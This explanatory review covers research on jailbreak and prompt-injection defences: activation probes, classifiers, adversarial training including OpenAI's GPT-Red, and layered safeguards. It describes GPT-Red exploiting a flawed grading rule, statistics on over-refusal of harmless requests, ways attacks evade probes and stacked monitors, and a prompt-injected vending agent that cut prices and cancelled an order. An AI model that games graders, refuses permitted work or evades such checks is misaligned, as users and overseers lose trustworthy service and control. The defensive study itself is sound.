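| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
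| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe largely solved the problem of length and beat the language model on known jailbreaks. But it missed more than 40% of the rewritten attacks, even though Gemini had produced them in a single pass without feedback from the probe. The language model missed half as many, so the two detectors again had different weaknesses. The team also tried using the probe first and sending only the cases where it was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

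A coding assistant may work for hours on ordinary tasks and then receive one request to destroy somebody else's data. A single label for the whole conversation would not show where the harm occurs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They had a language model divide conversations into passages and label each one separately. Their probe also keeps a small running memory, so earlier messages can influence the current score.

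The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text against a written policy. The team set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. With the limit at 1%, the figures fell to 65.0% and 27.7%. The two were nearly equal at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, with the probe catching 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 92.6%, so the probe's advantage was mainly in finding the harmful part. The comparison favours the probe because the team trained it for this task, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model.

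The probe slowed the system more than its computation alone would have, because the system had to wait for each score before releasing text. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's chips and by 0.6% when it had its own chip.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan. On the original Beam, 8.27% of the agent's attempts had succeeded, and only 0.56% both succeeded and escaped the probe. But 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. The agent had adapted its attacks to Beam but never to the probe, so an attacker who faced both might do better.

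### A probe that blocked no optimised attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe against a search that took the probe into account, as part of a wider experiment with seven safeguards. The probe read a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a 93.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. At its working threshold, the probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests.

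The probe blocked none of the 300 prompts that the search produced from the same requests. On average, these prompts scored 66.4 points lower than the plain versions. The highest score among them was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. The attack success rate was 73% with the probe and 74% without any safeguard.

The search could check whether the probe would block a prompt, but this check was barely necessary. Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the probe 800 prompts from searches against the unprotected model and against each of the seven safeguards, and it blocked only 30. Most prompts that worked on the model were already unlike those the probe classified as harmful.

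An AUROC measures a probe's performance on a collected set of prompts, but an attacker can write prompts unlike any in that set. A probe can learn any pattern that separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, whether or not it relates to harm. If the harmful examples are blunt and the harmless ones polite, the probe can separate them by tone, and an attacker can then get a low score by asking politely.

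There is direct evidence of such shortcuts. A second probe, on an early layer of Vicuna, distinguished two collections of harmless prompts from each other (AUROC 0.866) better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), so it was largely detecting the type of text. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* (2025) gives a simpler example. Its probes, meant to detect conversations with serious consequences, flagged a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit, presumably because of the word "emergency", and gave lower scores to jokes about serious subjects.

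Even if a probe has learned to detect something close to harm, an attacker can get past it by trying many wordings. Suppose 1% of the ways to word a request fall below the probe's threshold. The probe would then have a 99% detection rate in a test on ordinary prompts, but an attacker who tries 300 independent wordings would have a 95% chance of finding one that passes.

### Why the two results differ so much

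Anthropic's probe stopped nearly all the attacks in its test, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe stopped none of the attacks that the search produced. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Alotaibi and Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Vicuna-7B |
| Layers used | All | One |
| Text covered | Request and answer | Request |
| Attacks | About 7,000 by people, fixed in advance | 300 from a search that could check the probe |
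| Outcome | About 1.4% succeeded | None blocked |

The difference in attacks probably matters most, because Anthropic's test didn't let anyone revise a prompt after the probe caught it. The text each probe covers may matter too. A probe can miss a prompt that leads to a harmful answer, but if it keeps running while the model writes, it may still catch the answer. Anthropic also trained its probe on synthetic requests in many jailbreak styles, which should make it less likely to rely on plain wording. A larger model may also represent the meaning of a disguised request more clearly, though neither study tested this. Since neither changed one factor at a time, nobody knows how Anthropic's probe would do on its own against a similar search.

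A block rate can overstate how much protection a probe adds. On Llama-2, a second small model that refuses harmful requests much more readily than Vicuna, the same kind of probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, corresponding to the requests for which the search found no prompt that evaded the probe. But without a safeguard, the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests, so the probe was mostly blocking prompts that Llama-2 would have refused anyway.

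### Attacks aimed at the activations

In other studies from 2026, attacks directly targeted a probe's score. In several, the attackers had the model's weights and could calculate which prompt changes would lower the score. Two concern prompt injection, where the adversary is a third party, but the detector works the same way.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), text optimised against one probe cut the share of injections that probe caught from 100% to 48%. The same text barely affected a separate text classifier, whose share fell from 62.5% to 60%. This supports combining the two kinds of detector, although the attack targeted only the probe, and an attacker who knew about both could try to defeat both. *BASIS* (2026) tested a cascade built on probes and found that the full cascade still gave meaningful protection against such attacks. They did weaken it, especially when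 they targeted the probe that predicts whether an injection will succeed.

Robustness also varies from model to model. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe on a Llama model that caught every attack of two modified kinds, but only 65% of the attacks that testers had selected for their low probe scores. A probe on a Mistral model caught none of the modified attacks. In another test, the Llama probe stopped every attack, but it also stopped every harmless answer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that adaptive attacks could often defeat an activation-based defence whose reported attack success rate was 0%, while the strongest attacker succeeded 7% of the time against a rebuilt detector.

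Anthropic's red-teaming of its production system comes closest to testing what an ordinary customer could do without access to the weights or the probe's scores. The red-teamers could revise their prompts after each block, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. However, they faced the probe and the external classifier together, so the result is evidence for the combination, not for the probe alone.

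## Can the model itself be trained to resist manipulation?

Classifiers and probes check a model without changing it. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and can include attacks in that training. OpenAI's recent models have become much more resistant to prompt injection, and training against attacks is probably a large part of the reason, but the evidence on jailbreaks is weaker.

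### Ordinary refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, such as a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The resulting refusals can be unreliable under attack. In OpenAI's regular cybersecurity safety tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on examples from real traffic and 99.8% on synthetic ones. But OpenAI disclosed in September that the model refused only 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The gap is large, though the test sets may differ in more than wording.

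One cause is the training data. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, point out that collections of known attacks are limited in size, so a model quickly overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt. A model whose refusal training was mostly in plain English may not refuse a request in a rare language or an invented notation, even if it would refuse the same request in plain English. It can still understand the request because it learned to read from far more text than was used to train it to refuse.

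Experiments on activations suggest another cause. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that shifting the activations of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests can switch off refusal. Unfamiliar wording may have a similar effect if it makes the request resemble harmless text inside the model.

### Training against the worst attack

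Adversarial training means training a model on attacks built to defeat it. It has two levels, because the attacker looks for the most damaging version of each request while the developer looks for the model that suffers least from it:

minimise over θ: mean over harmful *x* of [ max over *a* in *S* of *L*(θ, *a*(*x*)) ] + β · mean over harmless *x* of *D*(θ, *x*)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and *S* is the set of attacks the developer accounts for. Each attack *a* turns a request *x* into a disguised version, *a*(*x*). The loss *L* is high when the model gives harmful help, and *D* is high when it answers a harmless request badly. The weight β sets how much helpfulness counts, and if it were zero, a model that refused every request would be optimal.

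Suppose one model gives harmful help on 10% of translated requests and 70% of role-played ones, while another gives it on 50% of each. The first model has a lower average, 40% compared with 50%. But an adversarial user would always choose role-play against the first model and succeed 70% of the time, compared with 50% against the second, so the second model does better on this objective.

Suppose that requests in cipher get through the second model 90% of the time. If *S* contains no ciphers, these failures don't add to the loss, so training doesn't fix them. Any protection against attacks outside *S* has to come from generalisation. The search for the worst attack also matters. Nobody can check every possible prompt, so each method uses the strongest attacks it can find, and a weak search produces a model that resists weak attacks.

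### From optimised prompts to altered activations

Researchers first developed adversarial training for small image classifiers, where *S* was the set of tiny changes to an image's pixels. Pixel values vary smoothly, so a computer can calculate which small change most increases the classifier's error. Words are discrete, so a search over prompts has to test many separate substitutions.

In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model on optimised attack prompts, using a method called R2D2. They kept a pool of prompts, improved some of them against the current model at each step, and trained the model to refuse them. Reusing the pool took less computation than starting every search from scratch. The model became much more robust to the kind of search used in training, but gained less against attacks that read like ordinary prose.

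Latent adversarial training avoids the search over words by changing the model's activations directly. Given a harmful request, the method adds a disturbance at one of the model's layers and adjusts it until the model starts to comply. It then trains the model to refuse while the disturbance is still in place. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the altered activations are

**h**′ = **h** + λ · **ε** / ‖**ε**‖

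where **h** is the original list of activations, **ε** is the direction of the disturbance and λ is its size. The attack set is now every shift of size λ at that layer. Activations vary smoothly, so the search is fast, and one shift may stand in for many different prompts that would push the model the same way. But some shifts may match no prompt that a user could type, and some prompts may have effects that no single shift reproduces.

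Earlier versions chose the disturbance in one of two ways. Some searched for the shift that made a fixed harmful answer most likely. Others used the average difference between the activations of harmless and harmful requests as the direction. Chen and colleagues object that both methods mostly produce one kind of failure, in which the model simply complies. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful answers in the form of fiction, computer code or hypothetical discussion.

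Their own method learns several disturbances together. It adds them at an early layer and measures how far each one moves the activations at a later layer, where the model's choice between refusing and complying forms. The search favors disturbances whose effects are large and different from one another. It scores the effects together using the nuclear norm, a measure of the size of a table of numbers that grows when the columns point in different directions. Two effects of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

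The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every disturbance. For harmless requests, a second term uses *D* from the objective above to penalise any departure from the original model's answers. The method made small open-weight models more resistant to jailbreaks without causing excessive refusals, and its disturbances did produce a wider variety of harmful answers.

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, dispense with the simulated attack. They start from the idea that a model about to produce harmful text has recognisable activations, whatever prompt led to them. Training runs harmful exchanges through the original model and the model being trained, and compares their activations:

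loss = *a* · max(0, cos(**h**new, **h**old)) on harmful text + *b* · ‖**h**new − **h**old‖ on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the new model's activations on harmful text away from those that would have led it to continue the text, and the output tends to break down into nonsense. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. In principle this protects against prompts that nobody has thought of, although Nasr and colleagues later bypassed it with attacks adapted to it. Developers still have to choose examples of harmful text for the training, so they need to cover the range of harmful answers rather than the range of attacks.

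### GPT-Red: an attacker trained against its targets

An attacker who is a customer of a hosted model can't alter its activations, so they write a message, see what happens and revise it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models in this way, and used it to train GPT-5.6.

Researchers had already trained attackers and defenders together. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) treats safety training as a game between two language models, and produces an attacker that the developer can reuse for testing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains such a pair in stages and examines which parts of the training most affect the balance between safety and usefulness. OpenAI's main additions were a much wider range of tasks and far more compute.

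Most of GPT-Red's training concerned prompt injection, and a smaller part concerned jailbreaks for harmful help. OpenAI uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly than usual. It includes indirect injection, the familiar kind, which comes from a third party, and direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, for example by extracting a PIN that the model was told to keep secret.

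OpenAI built most of the training environments from tasks it already used to teach its models skills, such as web research, handling email and calendars, and programming. The defender starts on the task, and the system pauses it at a chosen point, such as just before it reads a search result. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data, and can edit that one result or a few unimportant files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it is about to change.

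GPT-Red can then test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. After a test, it sometimes has access to everything the defender did and each token's probability, which is more than an ordinary customer can see. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing material a real outsider could not reach, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.

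If the attack is valid, the system inserts it and the defender continues. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it both resists the attack and completes the user's task, so refusing to work earns it nothing. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

Jailbreaks need a different score because an answer can be more or less harmful. A grader scores the defender's answer against the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score, and the defender is trained to lower it. OpenAI added two filters. One rejects attacks where the prompt already contains the forbidden material and the answer would only put it in another form, such as a translation, because the user would learn nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

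GPT-Red learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. In one environment, the defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program checking the answer counted the Chinese characters as a violation. An attacker can therefore earn rewards from a badly written rule without finding a real weakness in the model.

### Why OpenAI used many defenders and so much compute

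In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. OpenAI then trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. Attacks that an early attacker had found against one of nine defenders often failed against the other eight, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

Training only the attacker also gave poorer results than training both sides. An attacker trained this way did well against the model it had practised on but worse against others. When both sides trained, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks appeared only after the defender had learned to resist the simple ones.

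The most direct evidence that training against a learning attacker helps the defender comes from a controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues trained it against three kinds of attacker: a language model with fixed parameters, the same kind of model able to test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning. Training against the third made the defender improve fastest and end up most robust, measured on direct prompt injections kept out of training. Comparisons between OpenAI's releases are harder to interpret because the releases also differ in many other ways.

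An attacker that revised its attempt after each result succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts with the same number of queries to the defender. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much compute as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. According to Wallace and colleagues, this is the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because the training deliberately gives it harmful skills.

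Some of those skills carried over to unfamiliar settings. OpenAI's project announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), describes a recreation of a 2025 competition whose scenarios differed from those in training. GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Training accounts for only part of the difference. GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

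GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

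### What the defenders gained

OpenAI had already been using weaker precursors of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues write that these contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2, but the announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the first. The table gives the share of known indirect injections that successive models resisted in OpenAI's tests.

| Where the injection appears | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
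|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search results and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

The largest gain was against an attack that an early version of GPT-Red had found, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

GPT-Red also attacked the finished GPT-5.6 models. It succeeded in 0.05% of its direct attempts on Sol. Indirect attacks worked more often, in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). At Sol's indirect-attack rate, twenty independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI's indirect tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in production, so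 the rate for the whole system should be lower.

### Does the model only learn the attacks it has seen?

Adversarial training might only teach a model to resist the attacks it was trained on, so OpenAI designed several tests using material held back from training. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area of training, and the whole area of agentic coding, where the model works on software with files and other tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, although a grading error made one appear to succeed.

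So the objection is too strong as a claim about prompt injection, since the model resisted many attacks in an area where it had no adversarial training. But a substantial share of the hardest attacks still worked. GPT-Red also produced many of the attacks on both sides of the split, and these may share a style. The human attacks were different, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not revise them against it.

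The objection is stronger for jailbreaks. OpenAI tests its models, without the surrounding classifiers, against jailbreaks that adapt over several messages, and reports the worst case. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test, despite Sol's large gains on prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from the following month, again found jailbreak resistance comparable to that of recent models. OpenAI warns that the test is still changing and that its results are only a rough guide.

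A plausible reason the gains did not carry over is that a model can apply one general rule against prompt injection: text in a web page or an email has no authority to give orders. OpenAI trains its models on a ranking of this kind, with the system's instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. The ranking is little help when a user asks for something harmful, because users are entitled to make requests. The model has to judge the content instead, and GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages.

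Resistance to jailbreaks can improve too. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques but doesn't name them, so it is unclear how closely the test attacks resembled the ones in training.

In practice, developers repeat adversarial training as they find new attacks. OpenAI released a newly trained model for the agent in its Atlas browser, and strengthened the safeguards around it, after its automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection against the agent. This shortens how long a known attack keeps working, but OpenAI has to find the attack first.

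### Reasoning before answering

Recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they can work out what the user wants from a disguised request and compare it with the rules. OpenAI says this makes its reasoning models better at resisting attempts to get round its policies.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason for longer. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks. Against many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the amount of reasoning grew. There were important exceptions, and the researchers also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

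Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when they assumed that the attacker could see the reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This could be because longer reasoning is more likely to include something harmful. If each passage has a 1% chance of doing so, ten passages have a 10% chance of including it somewhere, and fifty have a 39% chance. An attacker who can read the reasoning would see the harmful passage even if the final answer is harmless.

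This is a good reason for developers to keep the reasoning hidden, but Wu and Xiang warn that hiding it is not enough, because attackers may extract it and a model that uses tools while it reasons can act on a bad idea before it answers. In a related attack, GPT-Red imitates the defending model's reasoning to get the model to treat the attacker's text as its own thinking.

Reasoning also seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when an attack resembles the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust, for example from adversarial training, gained the most. Less robust models also benefited once the researchers limited how far an attack could alter the input. If this holds for the largest models, extra reasoning will help least against the most unfamiliar attacks.

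The amount of reasoning therefore matters when comparing results. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 at roughly its high reasoning setting, while most ChatGPT users get quick answers. For the August update, OpenAI tested safety at the lowest setting, and Sol still resisted all the known injections in connected services. But GPT-5.5 had also scored 100% on that test, so it had become too easy to be informative.

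### Effects on helpfulness

A model can always become more robust by refusing more. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this and reports that training against GPT-Red did not affect its normal capabilities. This is believable for prompt injection, because the model being trained was rewarded only when it both resisted the attack and finished the user's task.

Refusing harmful requests conflicts more with answering legitimate ones in biology, where the line between the two is less clear. The table gives OpenAI's test results for the models without their surrounding classifiers.

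| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the models became safer on severe requests, but their refusals of harmless ones doubled from 15.2% to 30.4%. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refusals of harmless requests almost disappeared, while unsafe answers to severe requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. The trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals is not fixed, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.2 on both severe and harmless requests and only slightly worse on dual-use ones.

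OpenAI added training examples of unsafe requests that earlier models had refused too rarely and harmless requests they had refused too often. Anthropic similarly found that its classifiers stopped more attacks after training on more harmless examples. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

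## Do several layers protect better than one?

Developers combine classifiers, probes and refusal training because each misses some attacks. They call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the usual picture of a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Nuclear plants also use defence in depth, with monitoring and emergency plans in case normal operation fails.

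If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if they fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second. People who recommend stacking layers often assume independence because the layers look different, without measuring it.

### What correlated failures do to the arithmetic

When two layers read the same input, the share of attacks that gets past both is exactly

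joint breach rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that get past each layer alone, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With both shares at 10%, the square root is 0.09, so the joint rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ. Together, the two layers let through 1% if their failures are independent (ρ = 0), 6.4% at ρ = 0.6, and 10% at ρ = 1, where the second layer adds no protection.

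A second layer can still be worth having when its failures are correlated with the first's. At ρ = 0.6, it blocks 36% of the attacks that got past the first layer, compared with 90% if the failures were independent. The developer has to decide whether blocking those attacks justifies the extra computation and false positives.

ρ can also be low when one of the layers adds no protection. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 50%, including all those the first misses. Then ρ is only 0.33, even though the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

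Layers block fewer harmless requests when their errors overlap. Two layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block 1.99% if their errors are independent, but only 1% if they make the same errors. A second layer that makes different errors from the first may therefore stop more attackers but also block more honest users.

### Rules and model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured these correlations in systems that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One layer was a list of 174 text-matching rules. The other four were language models acting as judges (three Claude models and GPT-5.5). The table shows two typical pairs of layers on 560 actions that the system should block.

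| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Together, the rules and the judge missed close to the number of actions predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The two judges together missed nearly five times as many as predicted, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43.

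Yang also converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' typical miss rate. For the two judges, this gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. If a referral to a human reviewer counts as a miss, any two judges equalled 1.2–1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge equalled 1.9–2.1. Counting referrals as misses greatly raises the miss rate of some layers. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if a person catches everything it refers, but 9.8% if nobody reads the referrals.

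A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any three of the judges together already caught all the additional actions these rules caught.

But nobody adapted an attack to these layers. The rules weren't written for cloud systems, and they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection about those systems. An attacker who knows the rules can also word an action so that none of them matches. Low correlation between the layers on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform against an adversarial user.

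### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose activation probe blocked none of the optimised prompts, measured correlation with an attacker present. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and then repeated the experiment on Llama-2, using 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were:

- a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checks the request and the answer
- two activation probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer
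- a filter for text that the protected model finds improbable
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator that runs several randomly misspelled copies of the request and goes with the majority of the answers

An automated search attacked each safeguard separately three times, each time from a different random start. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that asking whether layers fail together mixes up three questions, and that answering one doesn't answer the others.

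One way to test whether layers share a weakness is to let an attacker write new prompts for each layer and check whether the same harmful requests get answered. On Vicuna, the correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Repeated runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguard correlated at 0.620 on average, so the correlations between safeguards don't necessarily indicate a shared weakness. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two runs will have the same result on many of them, with or without a safeguard.

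Five of the 21 pairs were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, but the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. No pair was distinguishable from the baseline. Among the pairs without the guard, the correlation fell by 71% when adjusted for how easy each request was. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment gives no reason to single out any particular combination.

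The formula describes whether two layers fail on the same prompt. To test this, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, 100 from each of the seven searches and 100 from a search against the bare model. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, because neither blocked anything. Four of the seven safeguards let through at least 770 of the 800 prompts and returned the model's own answer. The guard model blocked 786. Against this attacker, the stack had one effective filter and several that rarely acted, which a correlation alone would not have shown.

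Developers most need to know how often an attacker beats the whole stack. The table compares this rate with an estimate from the separate tests of each layer. The estimate counts a request as breached only if the search beat every layer in the stack on that request.

| Stack on Vicuna | Best member alone | Estimate from separate tests | Whole stack attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
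| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Text filter and token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |

Six safeguards together lowered the attack success rate from 74% on the unprotected model to 57%. Layering therefore helped, but less than separate tests of the safeguards had suggested. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

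Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the overoptimistic estimates to interactions between the safeguards. Chance in the search is probably a large part of the cause too. The text filter and the token statistic had blocked none of the 100 attacked prompts in an earlier check, yet the estimated attack success rate against that pair is 65%, well below the 74% with no protection. This can happen because the formula estimates how often separate attack runs would all succeed. Two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. The estimate therefore understates how often the same attacker would succeed in a single run. Under either explanation, a developer has to attack the assembled stack to know how strong it is.

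The guard model's apparent strength also depended on the attacker. It cut the first search's success rate from 74% to 3%. The researchers then tried an attack in which a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attack succeeded on only 22% of requests without any safeguard, but it still succeeded on 19% with the guard, using one-thirtieth as many tries as the first search. The first search produced prompts that still looked like jailbreaks, while the second attack reworded the request itself to seem harmless.

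The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for Vicuna alone. These requests were counterparts to the harmful ones, so the stack would refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests. Of the 83 refused requests, 60 were also refused by at least one safeguard tested separately. The other 23 were refused only when the safeguards ran together, because the system prompt and the aggregator both change the model's input.

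Both target models date from 2023, have 7 billion parameters and received only single-message attacks. Llama-2 refuses more readily, and even without a safeguard the search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, too few to measure correlations reliably. The baseline estimates for Llama-2 ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. None of 300 attempts got past the full stack on Llama-2, but the stack also refused every harmless request. The method works only when safeguards fail fairly often, so it is least informative about the most effective stacks. The percentages are weak evidence about Claude or GPT-6 Astra, which have far more elaborate protection.

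### Checking both the request and the answer

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) provides a clearer case of one layer adding something that another lacks. It tests a defense with two measures on the input and one on the output. One input measure marks the user's message as data, not instructions, and the other reminds the model of its safety rules. For the output measure, the same model reviews its answer in a fresh context, without the user's message.

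The researchers tested this on two small open-weight models with 300 harmful requests, first using a fixed set of prompts and then a language model attacker that had up to ten attempts at each request. The figures are attack success rates.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
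| Message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Both, plus review of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen's fixed test, using both input measures cut the attack success rate to 18.3%, only two percentage points lower than marking the message alone. Adding the review nearly halved that rate. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both input measures can fail in the same way because they depend on the model following an extra instruction while it reads the attacker's text, which the reviewer never sees.

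One figure they offer in support is weaker evidence than it looks. The ten-attempt attacker beat the reminder, used alone, on 73% of the requests where it also beat the marking. But the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.3. The attacker also wrote separate prompts for each measure, so the figure doesn't show whether one prompt would beat both.

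The review is limited by the judgement of the model that performs it. The layered defence still failed on 45% of requests on Qwen. It did better on Llama, but its small lead over the reminder alone could be due to chance. It also raised false refusals on deliberately tricky harmless requests, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of those came from the input measures. The review provided much of the protection but accounted for only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

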